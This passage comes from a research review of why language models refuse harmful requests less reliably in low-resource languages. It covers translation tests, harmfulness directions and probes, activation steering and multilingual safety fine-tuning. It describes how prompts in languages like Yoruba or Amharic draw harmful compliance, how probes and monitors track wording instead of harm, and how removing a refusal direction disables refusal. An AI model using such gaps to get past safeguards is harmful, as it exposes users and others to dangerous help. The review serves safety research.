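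The overall gap was also stable, ranging from 0.070 to 0.079 over three runs. But an average over thousands of answers would barely move between runs even if each answer varied a lot, so this stability doesn't show that the individual errors were biased in Piratla and colleagues' sense. To find out, researchers would have to compare repeated answers to the same question.

These results don't show that models understand harmful requests in Swahili. Religious articles rarely use words about fraud or weapons, and religious text may be unusually common in the training data for some low-resource languages. The results also come from newer and probably much larger models than most studies of refusal have used, so a comprehension score for Claude Sonnet 5 can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B refused so few harmful prompts in Swahili.

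A closer control uses harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful prompts at a largely stable rate across 12 languages, but refused 6.4% of these harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. The model may have been reacting to alarming words without fully understanding the sentences. Another model in the same study refused 94.0% of harmful prompts in English but only 74.0% in Turkish.

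### Translating the request first

Researchers can check whether a model understands a harmful request by having it restate the request in English. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, with requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly restated the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. Six larger or commercial models, in two groups, correctly restated between 60.1% and 94.7% in the same four languages.

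Small open models, which many studies of refusal use, often do not understand harmful requests in low-resource languages. Other models do better, so this failure is not inevitable in those languages. But those models may differ in size, training data and design, and the comparison doesn't show which of these explains their better results.

Nawal and colleagues then checked whether misunderstanding led to harmful answers. In their main experiment, each request came with the address of an English web page with material that would help with the harmful task. A model could refuse to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse to help. The researchers looked at the small models' replies after they had fetched the page, excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

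When these models understood a request in the four low-resource languages, 71.0% of their replies were harmful, compared with 67.9% for the same requests in English. When they did not understand it, 53.7% were harmful, compared with 63.8% in English. The models therefore gave harmful replies less often when they misunderstood the request. The harmful replies they still gave may have come from the English page, which a model could summarise without understanding the request. The models restated the requests in separate conversations, so a model may not have understood a request equally well both times.

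The commercial models, by contrast, understood more of the requests, but after fetching the page they gave harmful answers 60.7% of the time in the low-resource languages, compared with 46.5% in English. They also fetched the page more often, 70.9% of the time compared with 39.1%. Misunderstanding alone therefore does not explain these models' harmful answers well.

If a model can restate a request, it can extract the meaning, but this doesn't show whether using that meaning would have led it to refuse. A fuller test would compare how often the model refuses three prompts: the request in the original language, the model's own English translation of it in a new conversation, and a human-written English version. Suppose the refusal rates were 45%, 85% and 95%. The 40-point gap between the first two would represent refusals the model could have made from the content it extracted. The 10-point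 gap between the last two would reflect what its translation lost or changed.

The model should respond to the translation in a new conversation, because an instruction to translate and respond in the same reply may itself affect refusal. It could give the model more time to consider the request or make the task look like harmless language practice. The test also needs harmless prompts, to check whether translation makes the model refuse more often even when the request is harmless.

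If the model refuses a request once it has translated it into English, it had understood the request in the original language. It may have had too little safety training in that language, or this kind of model may need more safety examples in that language to learn to refuse. Refusal would recover in either case, so the test can't distinguish them. If the model can't translate the request, the test also can't show whether the cause is scarce pretraining data or the intrinsic difficulty of the language. If the model translates the request correctly but still answers it, that suggests weak safety training in English or a change in how the request reads.

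The limited evidence suggests that translation helps some models much more than others. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that smaller models and low-resource languages benefit from translation and extra processing in English, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gains little. In Piratla and colleagues' tests of factual knowledge, first translating questions into English raised DeepSeek's score for answering correctly in both languages from 23.7 to 36.2, while GPT-5's score barely changed, from 50.9 to 50.1.

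Newer models that write out their reasoning may already partly translate requests. Jain and colleagues observed that most of the models they tested tended to reason in English when given puzzles in other languages, while quoting parts of the original. None consistently translated the whole puzzle and then worked only from the translation. If a model already restates requests in English as it reasons, telling it to translate them may change little, even if it could understand the original.

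### Prompts that are unusually hard in one language

The tests so far mostly compare averages, which can hide a few prompts that models answer very differently after translation. A method from educational testing, called differential item functioning, can find them. It tests whether a question is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal overall ability.

A simple version gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's ability is 1 in English and 0 in Swahili. It should answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time in English and 50% of the time in Swahili. If it is correct only 27% of the time in Swahili, the question has a difficulty of 1 in that language, and the model's lower ability in Swahili can't explain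 the drop from 50% to 27%.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method to about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. After they allowed for each language's overall difficulty, 48.3% of the questions they tested on a maths benchmark and 31.8% of those on a general knowledge benchmark were significantly harder or easier than in English. Swahili had the highest share of such questions on the knowledge benchmark, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on the maths benchmark, at 63%.

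Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from individual questions rather than from the language, and that retranslating or removing those questions could fix it. But their method can't rule out a problem with the language as a whole. They put English and Swahili on the same scale by using the questions whose difficulty rankings changed least across languages as fixed points. If every question were harder in Swahili by the same amount, this scaling would remove the difference and the method would flag no questions.

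Applied to refusal, the method would use harmful prompts as the questions and a model's overall tendency to refuse them as its ability. Trouble with rare words should affect prompts that contain those words, including harmless ones. Scarce safety examples should affect prompts about particular kinds of harm, such as scams that the English examples never covered. A mistranslated prompt should produce unusual results in one language until someone corrects it. But an equal drop in refusals across all prompts could come from intrinsic difficulty or from either shortage of data, and the method would remove that drop before the analysis began.

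Dhar and colleagues did not test refusal, and applying their method to it would take many more models than most studies use. The method would estimate how hard a prompt is to refuse from the share of models that refuse it. With three models, as in Aziz and colleagues' study, and one reply from each, a prompt can have only four possible scores in any language.

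## Does the model recognise a harmful request that it fails to refuse?

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of whether it recognised a request as harmful. With an open model, researchers can also check whether the numbers it computes while processing a request differ between harmful and harmless requests. If they differ in Yoruba but the model still answers the harmful requests, the failure comes after recognition. If they don't differ, the model didn't recognise the harm.

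### Directions and scores

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each activation contains 3,584 numbers. The last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt, so researchers usually examine that one.

The harmfulness direction is the average activation of many harmful prompts minus the average activation of many harmless prompts, scaled to length 1. A prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activation lies along this direction, calculated by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results.

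In an invented model with two numbers per activation, the average harmless prompt is at (1, 2) and the average harmful one is at (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt at (2, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 along this direction. The average harmless prompt scores 2.2 and the average harmful one 7.2, so the new prompt is three-fifths of the way from harmless to harmful.

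The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the usual measure of how well such scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it stays the same if every score in a language falls by the same amount, but the model's refusal rate may change. For simplicity, the next example assumes that a model refuses every prompt that scores above some cut-off.

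| Invented scores | English | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 7, 5, 4, 2 | 7, 4, 4, 1 |
| Harmless prompts | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0, −1 | 6, 5, 2, 0 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Refused with a cut-off of 5 | 4 harmful, 0 harmless | 1 harmful, 0 harmless | 1 harmful, 1 harmless |
| Refused with a cut-off of 3 | 4 harmful, 0 harmless | 3 harmful, 0 harmless | 3 harmful, 2 harmless |

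The model refuses one in four harmful prompts in both X and Y when it uses the cut-off that suits English. In X, the scores still separate harmful from harmless prompts but are lower than in English, so a lower cut-off restores most of the refusals. In Y, the scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap, so a lower cut-off also makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers disagree about whether low-resource languages are more like X or Y.

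### One direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English prompts with machine translations into 13 languages. They used the English prompts to compute a refusal direction in a model's activations. Adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse more often in the other languages, and removing it made the model refuse less often. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. The directions were also roughly parallel across languages, so the models seemed to use one refusal mechanism for all of them.

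If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why refusal fails in some languages. Wang and colleagues blamed poor separation of harmful from harmless prompts, which they measured with silhouette scores. For each prompt, a silhouette compares its average distance a from prompts of the same kind with its average distance b from prompts of the other kind:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

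The score, averaged over all prompts, is near 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models measured. But the scores do not explain the failures in Yoruba, where refusals were by far the least reliable.

| | Silhouette, German | Silhouette, Yoruba | Compliance, German | Compliance, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.5% | 82.9% |
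| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 56.6% |

In two of the three models, harmful and harmless prompts had a higher silhouette score, meaning better separation, in Yoruba than in German, yet the models complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba and few in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts are tightly bunched, which raises the score even if the harmless prompts are close to them. That may be right, but then the score is a poor measure of the separation they use to explain why models refuse less reliably in some languages.

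### Scores that slip down

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and reached a conclusion closer to X. They computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest was well above chance. Several combinations of model and language had both a high AUC and a low refusal rate. In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

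If the scores have only dropped, a cut-off set for that language should restore refusal. To test this, the researchers trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They pushed the model's activations along the harmfulness direction when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, and removed that direction when it labelled the prompt harmless. They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones.

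The method raised average selectivity in the six low-resource languages from 34.0 to 54.5, a gain of about 20 points. Two existing steering methods that used the same examples averaged 33.6 and 6.8, but they are weak baselines because neither improved on the unmodified models. Selectivity in high-resource languages was about 87 without any steering, so the method closed roughly two-fifths of the gap.

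| Selectivity, low-resource languages | Unmodified | Steered, no examples in the language | Steered, 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma made most of their gains without any examples in the target language. Llama got worse until the researchers supplied some, as one would expect if its scores had shifted further from the high-resource cut-off.

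The models still failed to refuse some harmful prompts, but for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of these prompts as harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% as harmful, but the push did not produce a refusal. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful prompts, yet Qwen refused only 32.2%, up from 4.4%. This may be partly because Qwen writes Amharic too badly to produce a recognisable refusal, and the judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals.

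### Weak clusters in Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova found weaker cluster separation in Tajik and Bashkir, which have even lower resource classes than Yoruba. In Qwen2.5-14B, the silhouette was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Adding the English direction to the activations cut compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model still answered about half of the harmful prompts it had answered before.

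Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts also worked badly. Ivanova concludes that they do not reliably affect refusal in any language, including their own. That conclusion is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian prompts from 25% to 72%. A direction computed from a language in which the model almost never refuses can therefore still capture part of the signal that controls refusal in other languages.

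A low silhouette is compatible with a high AUC, so these results need not contradict Aziz and colleagues. A silhouette depends on distances across all the numbers in an activation, most of which have nothing to do with harm. Suppose an activation has 200 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful and harmless averages differ by 4 along the harmfulness direction. Two prompts of the same kind are then about 20 apart, and two of different kinds about 20.4. The silhouette is only 0.02, lower than Bashkir's, but the AUC along the harmfulness direction is 0.998.

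Ivanova reports no AUCs, so Bashkir and Tajik could resemble either X or Y. Ivanova also took the main measurements at the layer that worked best for English, which can make the signal in other languages look weaker than it is. The Bashkir signal lined up best with English several layers later, and the Tajik signal several layers earlier.

### Less than a tenth of the English signal

The bleakest figures come from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They computed a separate direction for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, without scaling it to length 1, and compared each with the English direction in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Native speakers had corrected the translations of the harmful prompts. The comparison used a measure called the retained component:

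retained component = (length in the other language / length in English) × cosine of the angle between them.

It was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

The retained component falls when a direction is shorter than the English one or points a different way, and the change of direction accounted for most of the fall. Dividing the published retained components by the published cosines shows that the directions in the African languages were about 28% to 60% as long as the English ones. Apart from Swahili in Llama, they were also almost at right angles to the English direction, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.14. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had found roughly parallel directions in other languages, and Aziz and colleagues had successfully used a direction from a high-resource language to rank prompts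 in Amharic and Swahili.

The harmless prompts probably explain much of this conflict. PolyRefuse uses translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless English prompts from a dataset of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel sentences, and those for the other African languages from general instruction data. Each direction therefore also reflects other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as topic and style, and in Oppong and colleagues' study those differences are not the same for English as for the African languages.

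In the next example, the first number in each direction represents harm, and the other two represent differences in topic and style.

| Invented example | English | Other language | Retained component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm signal, different harmless prompts | (3, 10, 0) | (3, 0, 10) | 8% |
| No harm signal, same harmless prompts | (3, 10, 0) | (0, 10, 0) | 92% |

A model that recognises harm equally well in both languages can retain 8%, and one that doesn't recognise it at all in the other language can retain 92%. The real distortions may be smaller, but Oppong and colleagues' design understates how alike the languages are to the model, while the PolyRefuse design overstates it.

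Oppong and colleagues also suggest that the models understand the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. They cite the fact that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same prompts gave almost identical directions, with cosines of 0.95 or more. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both, which would make the two directions similar whether or not the model understood the prompts. In their main text, they also present a Swahili reply from Mistral as a case of clear understanding without refusal, but in the note beside the example they describe the model's understanding as limited or absent. Native speakers also found severe corruption in Qwen's Amharic replies, which supports the idea that the model struggles to write a refusal in that language.

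### Harm or just wording?

PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from safety tests and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A score could therefore separate the two groups by topic or phrasing, even if it doesn't measure harm.

Experiments in English show a serious risk that probes detect wording or sentence structure rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from everyday ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. The researchers then replaced the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these innocent prompts as harmless. Accuracy mostly recovered when the researchers also rephrased the prompts. A simple classifier that counted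 words and short phrases, with no access to the model's activations, did nearly as well as the probes on the original test.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) removes most of these cues by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form that asks for a different action. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that a direction that had separated prompts from different sources almost perfectly had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.69 on these pairs. Even in English, then, much of what a harmfulness direction detects may be topic and form.

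Balani and Panda tested the idea in other languages. They trained one probe on English prompts from the same kinds of sources as PolyRefuse and another on XSTest, a set of harmless English prompts that sound dangerous and harmful prompts that resemble them. They then applied both probes to machine translations into nine languages.

| AUC | Qwen2.5-7B, everyday harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, dangerous-sounding harmless prompts | Aya-Expanse-8B, dangerous-sounding harmless prompts |
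|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Vietnamese | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

With everyday harmless prompts, the results matched the reassuring ones that Aziz and colleagues had reported. With harder harmless prompts, performance in Amharic was close to chance, and Telugu and Swahili were well below the other languages. Aziz and colleagues' own results include a hint of the same problem. On Indonesian prompts, their classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots, harms that people can describe without alarming words.

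Poor translation could account for some of the fall in AUC. An XSTest prompt and its harmful counterpart may differ by a single word, and Balani and Panda used a small translation model that could easily lose it. They checked the translations by translating the prompts back into English and measuring how many character sequences matched the original. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain all of the fall, although a check on overall wording can miss the loss of the one word that distinguishes a harmful prompt from a safe one.

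Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a better-preserved signal in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They matched 100 harmful prompts with harmless ones and translated both sets into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the English direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly parallel to those of the Indian languages, with a cosine of about 0.9. The Indian-language directions were shorter, at 22 to 25 units compared with 37 for English.

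This is the best evidence that the signal survives translation but weakens, because the harmful and harmless prompts no longer differ so much in other ways. But Sarvam's developers designed it for these languages, so the result may not extend to Qwen in Amharic. Together, the two studies suggest that real recognition of harm persists in languages a model handles fairly well and fades towards nothing in those it barely handles.

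### Information the model may not use

Even if a probe detects harm rather than wording, the model might not use that information, since a model's activations contain a lot of information that has no effect on its replies. The steering experiments provide some evidence that the model does use it, because changing the activations along the harmfulness direction changes how often the model refuses.

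Recovered refusals, however, are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. Earlier work that Aziz and colleagues cite found that adding such a direction also makes a model refuse harmless English prompts. If adding it strongly enough makes the model refuse any prompt, a recovered refusal shows that the model can refuse in that language, but not that it had recognised the harm. Aziz and colleagues use an external classifier to select which prompts receive the direction, so the classifier is partly responsible for the model refusing harmful prompts and not harmless ones.

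Kompella and Mahajan's test avoids this problem. They applied the same push to harmful and harmless prompts that Sarvam had been answering in the Indian languages, without a classifier to choose between them. The model then refused 65% of the harmful prompts and only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random push of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts. Since the harmful and harmless prompts received the same push, the difference between them must come from something the model had already computed about the prompts. In this model, the failure therefore seems to come after recognition.

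They also found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. This suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, which fits an earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can treat a prompt as harmful and still comply, or treat it as harmless and still refuse.

A stricter test is whether internal scores catch more harmful prompts than the model already refuses, at the same rate of false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) applies this test to several kinds of internal measure and concludes that they do not. If that also held in low-resource languages, the model would recognise few harmful requests beyond those it already refuses.

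Aziz and colleagues' figures suggest that it may not hold there. Qwen2.5-7B refused 22.9% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 9.0% of harmless ones. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, a score with an AUC of 0.85 would catch about 55% of harmful prompts, more than twice as many as the model refused, while flagging the same 9.0% of harmless ones. But the harmless prompts here are the easy ones from Alpaca. A fair test would measure both the score and the model's refusals on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and none of these studies reports such a test across languages.

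### Why a weak signal doesn't identify the cause

A weak harmfulness signal and a misunderstood request could each result from too little pretraining data in the language or from the language's intrinsic difficulty. Difficulty would be the cause if, for example, a tokenizer split Amharic words into so many fragments that the model lost some of the meaning no matter how much Amharic it was trained on.

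Balani and Panda tried to separate these explanations by counting tokens. The AUC tended to fall more in languages that needed more tokens per English word. Once they accounted for token count and translation quality, resource tier no longer significantly predicted the fall, but token count didn't either. Nine languages are too few to tell which explanation is right. Qwen needs about as many tokens per English word for Hindi (5.3) as for Amharic (5.2), but the AUC fell by 0.07 in Hindi and 0.42 in Amharic. Hindi has much more text online, so this comparison suggests that the problem is too little training data, though the Hindi translations were also better.

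Tajik's grammar is also unlikely to explain its weak signal. Tajik and Persian speakers can understand each other, and results for Persian prompts are much better, though they come from a smaller Qwen model.

Aziz and colleagues used 32 examples of each kind to adjust a classifier outside the model, and never trained the model on them. Their success in repairing refusal with so few examples shows that the activations contained usable information, but it doesn't establish whether the model lacked safety data. The model might have failed to refuse despite that information because its safety training included no Khmer or Sinhala, or because the signal in those languages was too faint to trigger the refusals it had learned in English. A faint signal could in turn come from scarce text or from the language itself.

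## Does more training in a language restore refusal?

Tests on finished models can show where refusal fails, but not whether more data would fix it. The most direct way to find out is to change the training by adding safety examples or general text in a language. The results should differ depending on why refusal fails.

| Main cause of the gap | Add safety examples in the language | Add general text, then repeat the same safety training |
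|---|---|---|
| Pretraining scarcity | Little change | Refusal recovers |
| Safety-data scarcity | Refusal recovers | Little change |
| Intrinsic difficulty | Little change | Little change |

These predictions are simplified, since a language may have too little general text and too few safety examples, or may just need more text than English does. Experiments can separate pretraining scarcity from intrinsic difficulty only by adding general text, but almost all the published ones add safety examples.

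### Equal safety examples in ten languages

In an early experiment, Shen and colleagues machine-translated English safety examples into nine other languages and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa2 on all ten sets together. Five of the languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). The harmful rates below count only on-topic replies to harmful prompts.

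| LLaMa2 7B (%) | Harmful, high tier | Harmful, low tier | On topic, high tier | On topic, low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones, so the gap between them grew from 3 points to 13. The paper gives the high-resource drop as 23.0, apparently because it subtracts from 80.4 instead of 77.4. The same error turns a 41.8-point drop for Meta's chat version into 44.8. *LSR* (2026), which introduces a safety test for West African languages, repeats that figure as "approximately 45%".

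The gap could hardly have appeared before safety training, because a model that hasn't learned to refuse won't refuse harmful requests in Igbo or any other language, however well it understands them. The similar starting rates therefore don't show that LLaMa2 understood both groups of languages equally well.

Reinforcement learning undid much of the progress. The harmful rate went back up by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages and 7.4 in the low-resource ones. The reward model seems to be the cause. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it scored a good reply above a bad one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages it did so 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, so its scores there could not have taught the model to refuse.

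The harmful rates also exclude most replies, because LLaMa2's replies were usually off topic. After fine-tuning, refusals as a share of all replies rose from about 8% to 16% in high-resource languages and from 5% to 8% in low-resource ones. The model learned less in low-resource languages, but it refused fewer than one in five prompts in every language, including English.

### Was pretraining the bottleneck?

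Shen and colleagues concluded that models refuse less reliably in some languages because they had too little pretraining in them. The safety data was balanced across languages, which seemed to rule out a shortage of safety examples. But bad translations or the intrinsic difficulty of a language could also explain why the model learned so little from those examples.

One test of whether more training narrows the gap used ALMA, a version of LLaMa2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 55.0% in the high-resource languages and 68.2% in the low-resource ones. Both figures are 2.4 points lower than LLaMa2's, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If scarce text had caused the gap, extra text in the low-resource languages should have narrowed it. But the paper doesn't report how much of ALMA's extra text was in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or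 Urdu. There may have been too little to make a difference, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Bad translation is a serious rival explanation. Shen and colleagues used a small open translation model for the training examples, test prompts and replies, and they acknowledge that it added noise. If it turned a refusal and a harmful answer into similarly garbled Kamba sentences, no reward model could tell which was better. Kamba speakers could settle this by choosing between the translated replies themselves. The problem would be the reward model if they chose correctly 90% of the time, and the translations if they scored around 50%, as the reward model did.

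The harmful rate fell most in English, the only language whose safety examples needed no translation. It dropped by 34 points, from 86% to 52%. In Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, the high-resource languages with translated examples, it fell by an average of 16.5 points, only about 7 more than in the low-resource languages.

Another of Shen and colleagues' training runs suggests that safety examples mattered more than the paper's conclusion implies. When they fine-tuned the model on the English examples alone, the harmful rate fell to 43% in English but barely changed elsewhere, averaging 71.3% in the other four high-resource languages and 79.6% in the low-resource ones. (The paper prints 81.6% for the low-resource average, which does not match its figures for the individual languages.) With examples in all ten languages, these averages were 12.5 and 9.0 points lower, respectively.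 The translated examples therefore helped the low-resource languages nearly as much as the high-resource ones, although the ten-language run also used more examples in total.

Safety training barely changed the harmful rate in Kamba, which was 74% before training, 73% after fine-tuning in ten languages, and 75% after fine-tuning on Kamba alone. Scarce text, bad translation, and a language that is hard for the model would each produce these results, so they don't identify the cause.

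### What carries over from English

Safety training in English can carry over well when the task is simpler than refusal. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models to avoid toxic text such as insults and slurs, using 24,576 pairs of English passages. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimises

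−log σ(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)]).

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. Δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's current probability of writing a reply to its probability before this training, and the constant β sets how much the difference counts.

Before training, mGPT, a small multilingual model, had a 46.8% chance of writing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, averaged over 17 languages. Training reduced that to 3.9%. Li and colleagues traced the effect to 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons, the units that respond to patterns in the text. These neurons promoted toxic words in several languages, so suppressing their activity in English also suppressed it in other languages.

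The benefit was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages in which mGPT was trained on the least text. This fits pretraining scarcity, but distance from English could also partly explain it, because close relatives such as Dutch and German improved most. Czech supports scarcity, since it uses the Latin alphabet and still improved little. Toxicity fell more in languages whose sentences the model represented much like their English translations (a correlation of 0.73), as we would expect under either explanation.

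Refusal is harder to transfer than avoiding toxic text. A model can avoid toxic text by suppressing certain words as it writes, but to refuse a request it has to recognise what the request is for, and many dangerous requests contain no toxic words. The 17 languages also included no low-resource ones, because the tool that scored toxicity did not support them.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested refusal itself in 12 European languages. The researchers started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B that other developers had altered to remove the refusal direction. They then trained these models with DPO on 2,889 examples per language, each pairing a refusal with a harmful reply. Language models wrote the prompts and replies directly in each language, so no translation was needed.

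The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. This table shows some of the results as the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Safety examples in | English | French | Polish | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 74.7 | 49.7 | 79.0 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
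| Polish | 12.0 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 8.8 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 12.3 | 33.0 | 18.0 | 8.1 |

English examples improved refusal in Latvian slightly more than Latvian examples did, and after training on Latvian examples, the model still answered 35% of harmful prompts in English. The model may have learned less from each Latvian example because it had been trained on less Latvian, or the Latvian examples may have been worse, since language models wrote them too.

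Training on fewer than 3,000 examples cut the rate of harmful answers in Latvian from 54% to 8% or less. Meta's original model, with its refusal direction intact, gave harmful answers to 34.6% of the same prompts. The retraining added no general text, so neither scarce Latvian text nor the difficulty of Latvian can have made most of those failures unavoidable.

The comparison makes the retrained model look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the same process generated the training and test prompts, so the model was tested on prompts very similar to those it was trained on. Second, after English-only training, the share of the 8B model's replies that were in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal to a Czech prompt is safe, but it suggests that the model handled the request by switching to English.

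The 70B model kept replying in the user's language, so its results are easier to interpret. They are averages across the study's six Slavic and Baltic languages, which the paper calls low-resource.

| Languages in the safety training, 70B model | Number of examples | Harmful answers, Slavic and Baltic languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 9.1% |
| Six Western European languages | 17,334 | 5.2% |
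| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone prevented most of the harmful answers, and adding the other languages prevented most of the rest. In Slovenian, the rate of harmful answers was still 19.8% with English examples alone, compared with 1.5% when the training covered all 12 languages. The sets with more languages also had more examples overall, so some of the improvement may have come from the number of examples rather than the languages. These results are good evidence that a shortage of safety examples can cause a refusal gap in languages that a model reads fairly well. We can infer little from them about Tajik or Yoruba, which have far less text online than Polish or Czech.

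The 8B model did not follow this pattern. According to the paper, the 12-language set worked best for both models, but in its table the 8B model gave harmful answers more often in the Slavic and Baltic languages after that training (6.0%) than after English-only training (3.3%). Replies in English may have helped the English-only version.

Safety training can fail to carry over even to a language with plenty of text. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, fine-tuned small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on safety examples in English or in both English and Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Adding Italian examples didn't reliably help either, and repeatedly did less well than other methods. Changing the instructions in the prompt, which requires no retraining, generally worked better. A shortage of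 Italian text probably doesn't explain such erratic results. Fine-tuning seems unreliable in small models, so a failed attempt in Hausa or Kamba doesn't prove that the language caused the failure.

### Learning to refuse in Hausa

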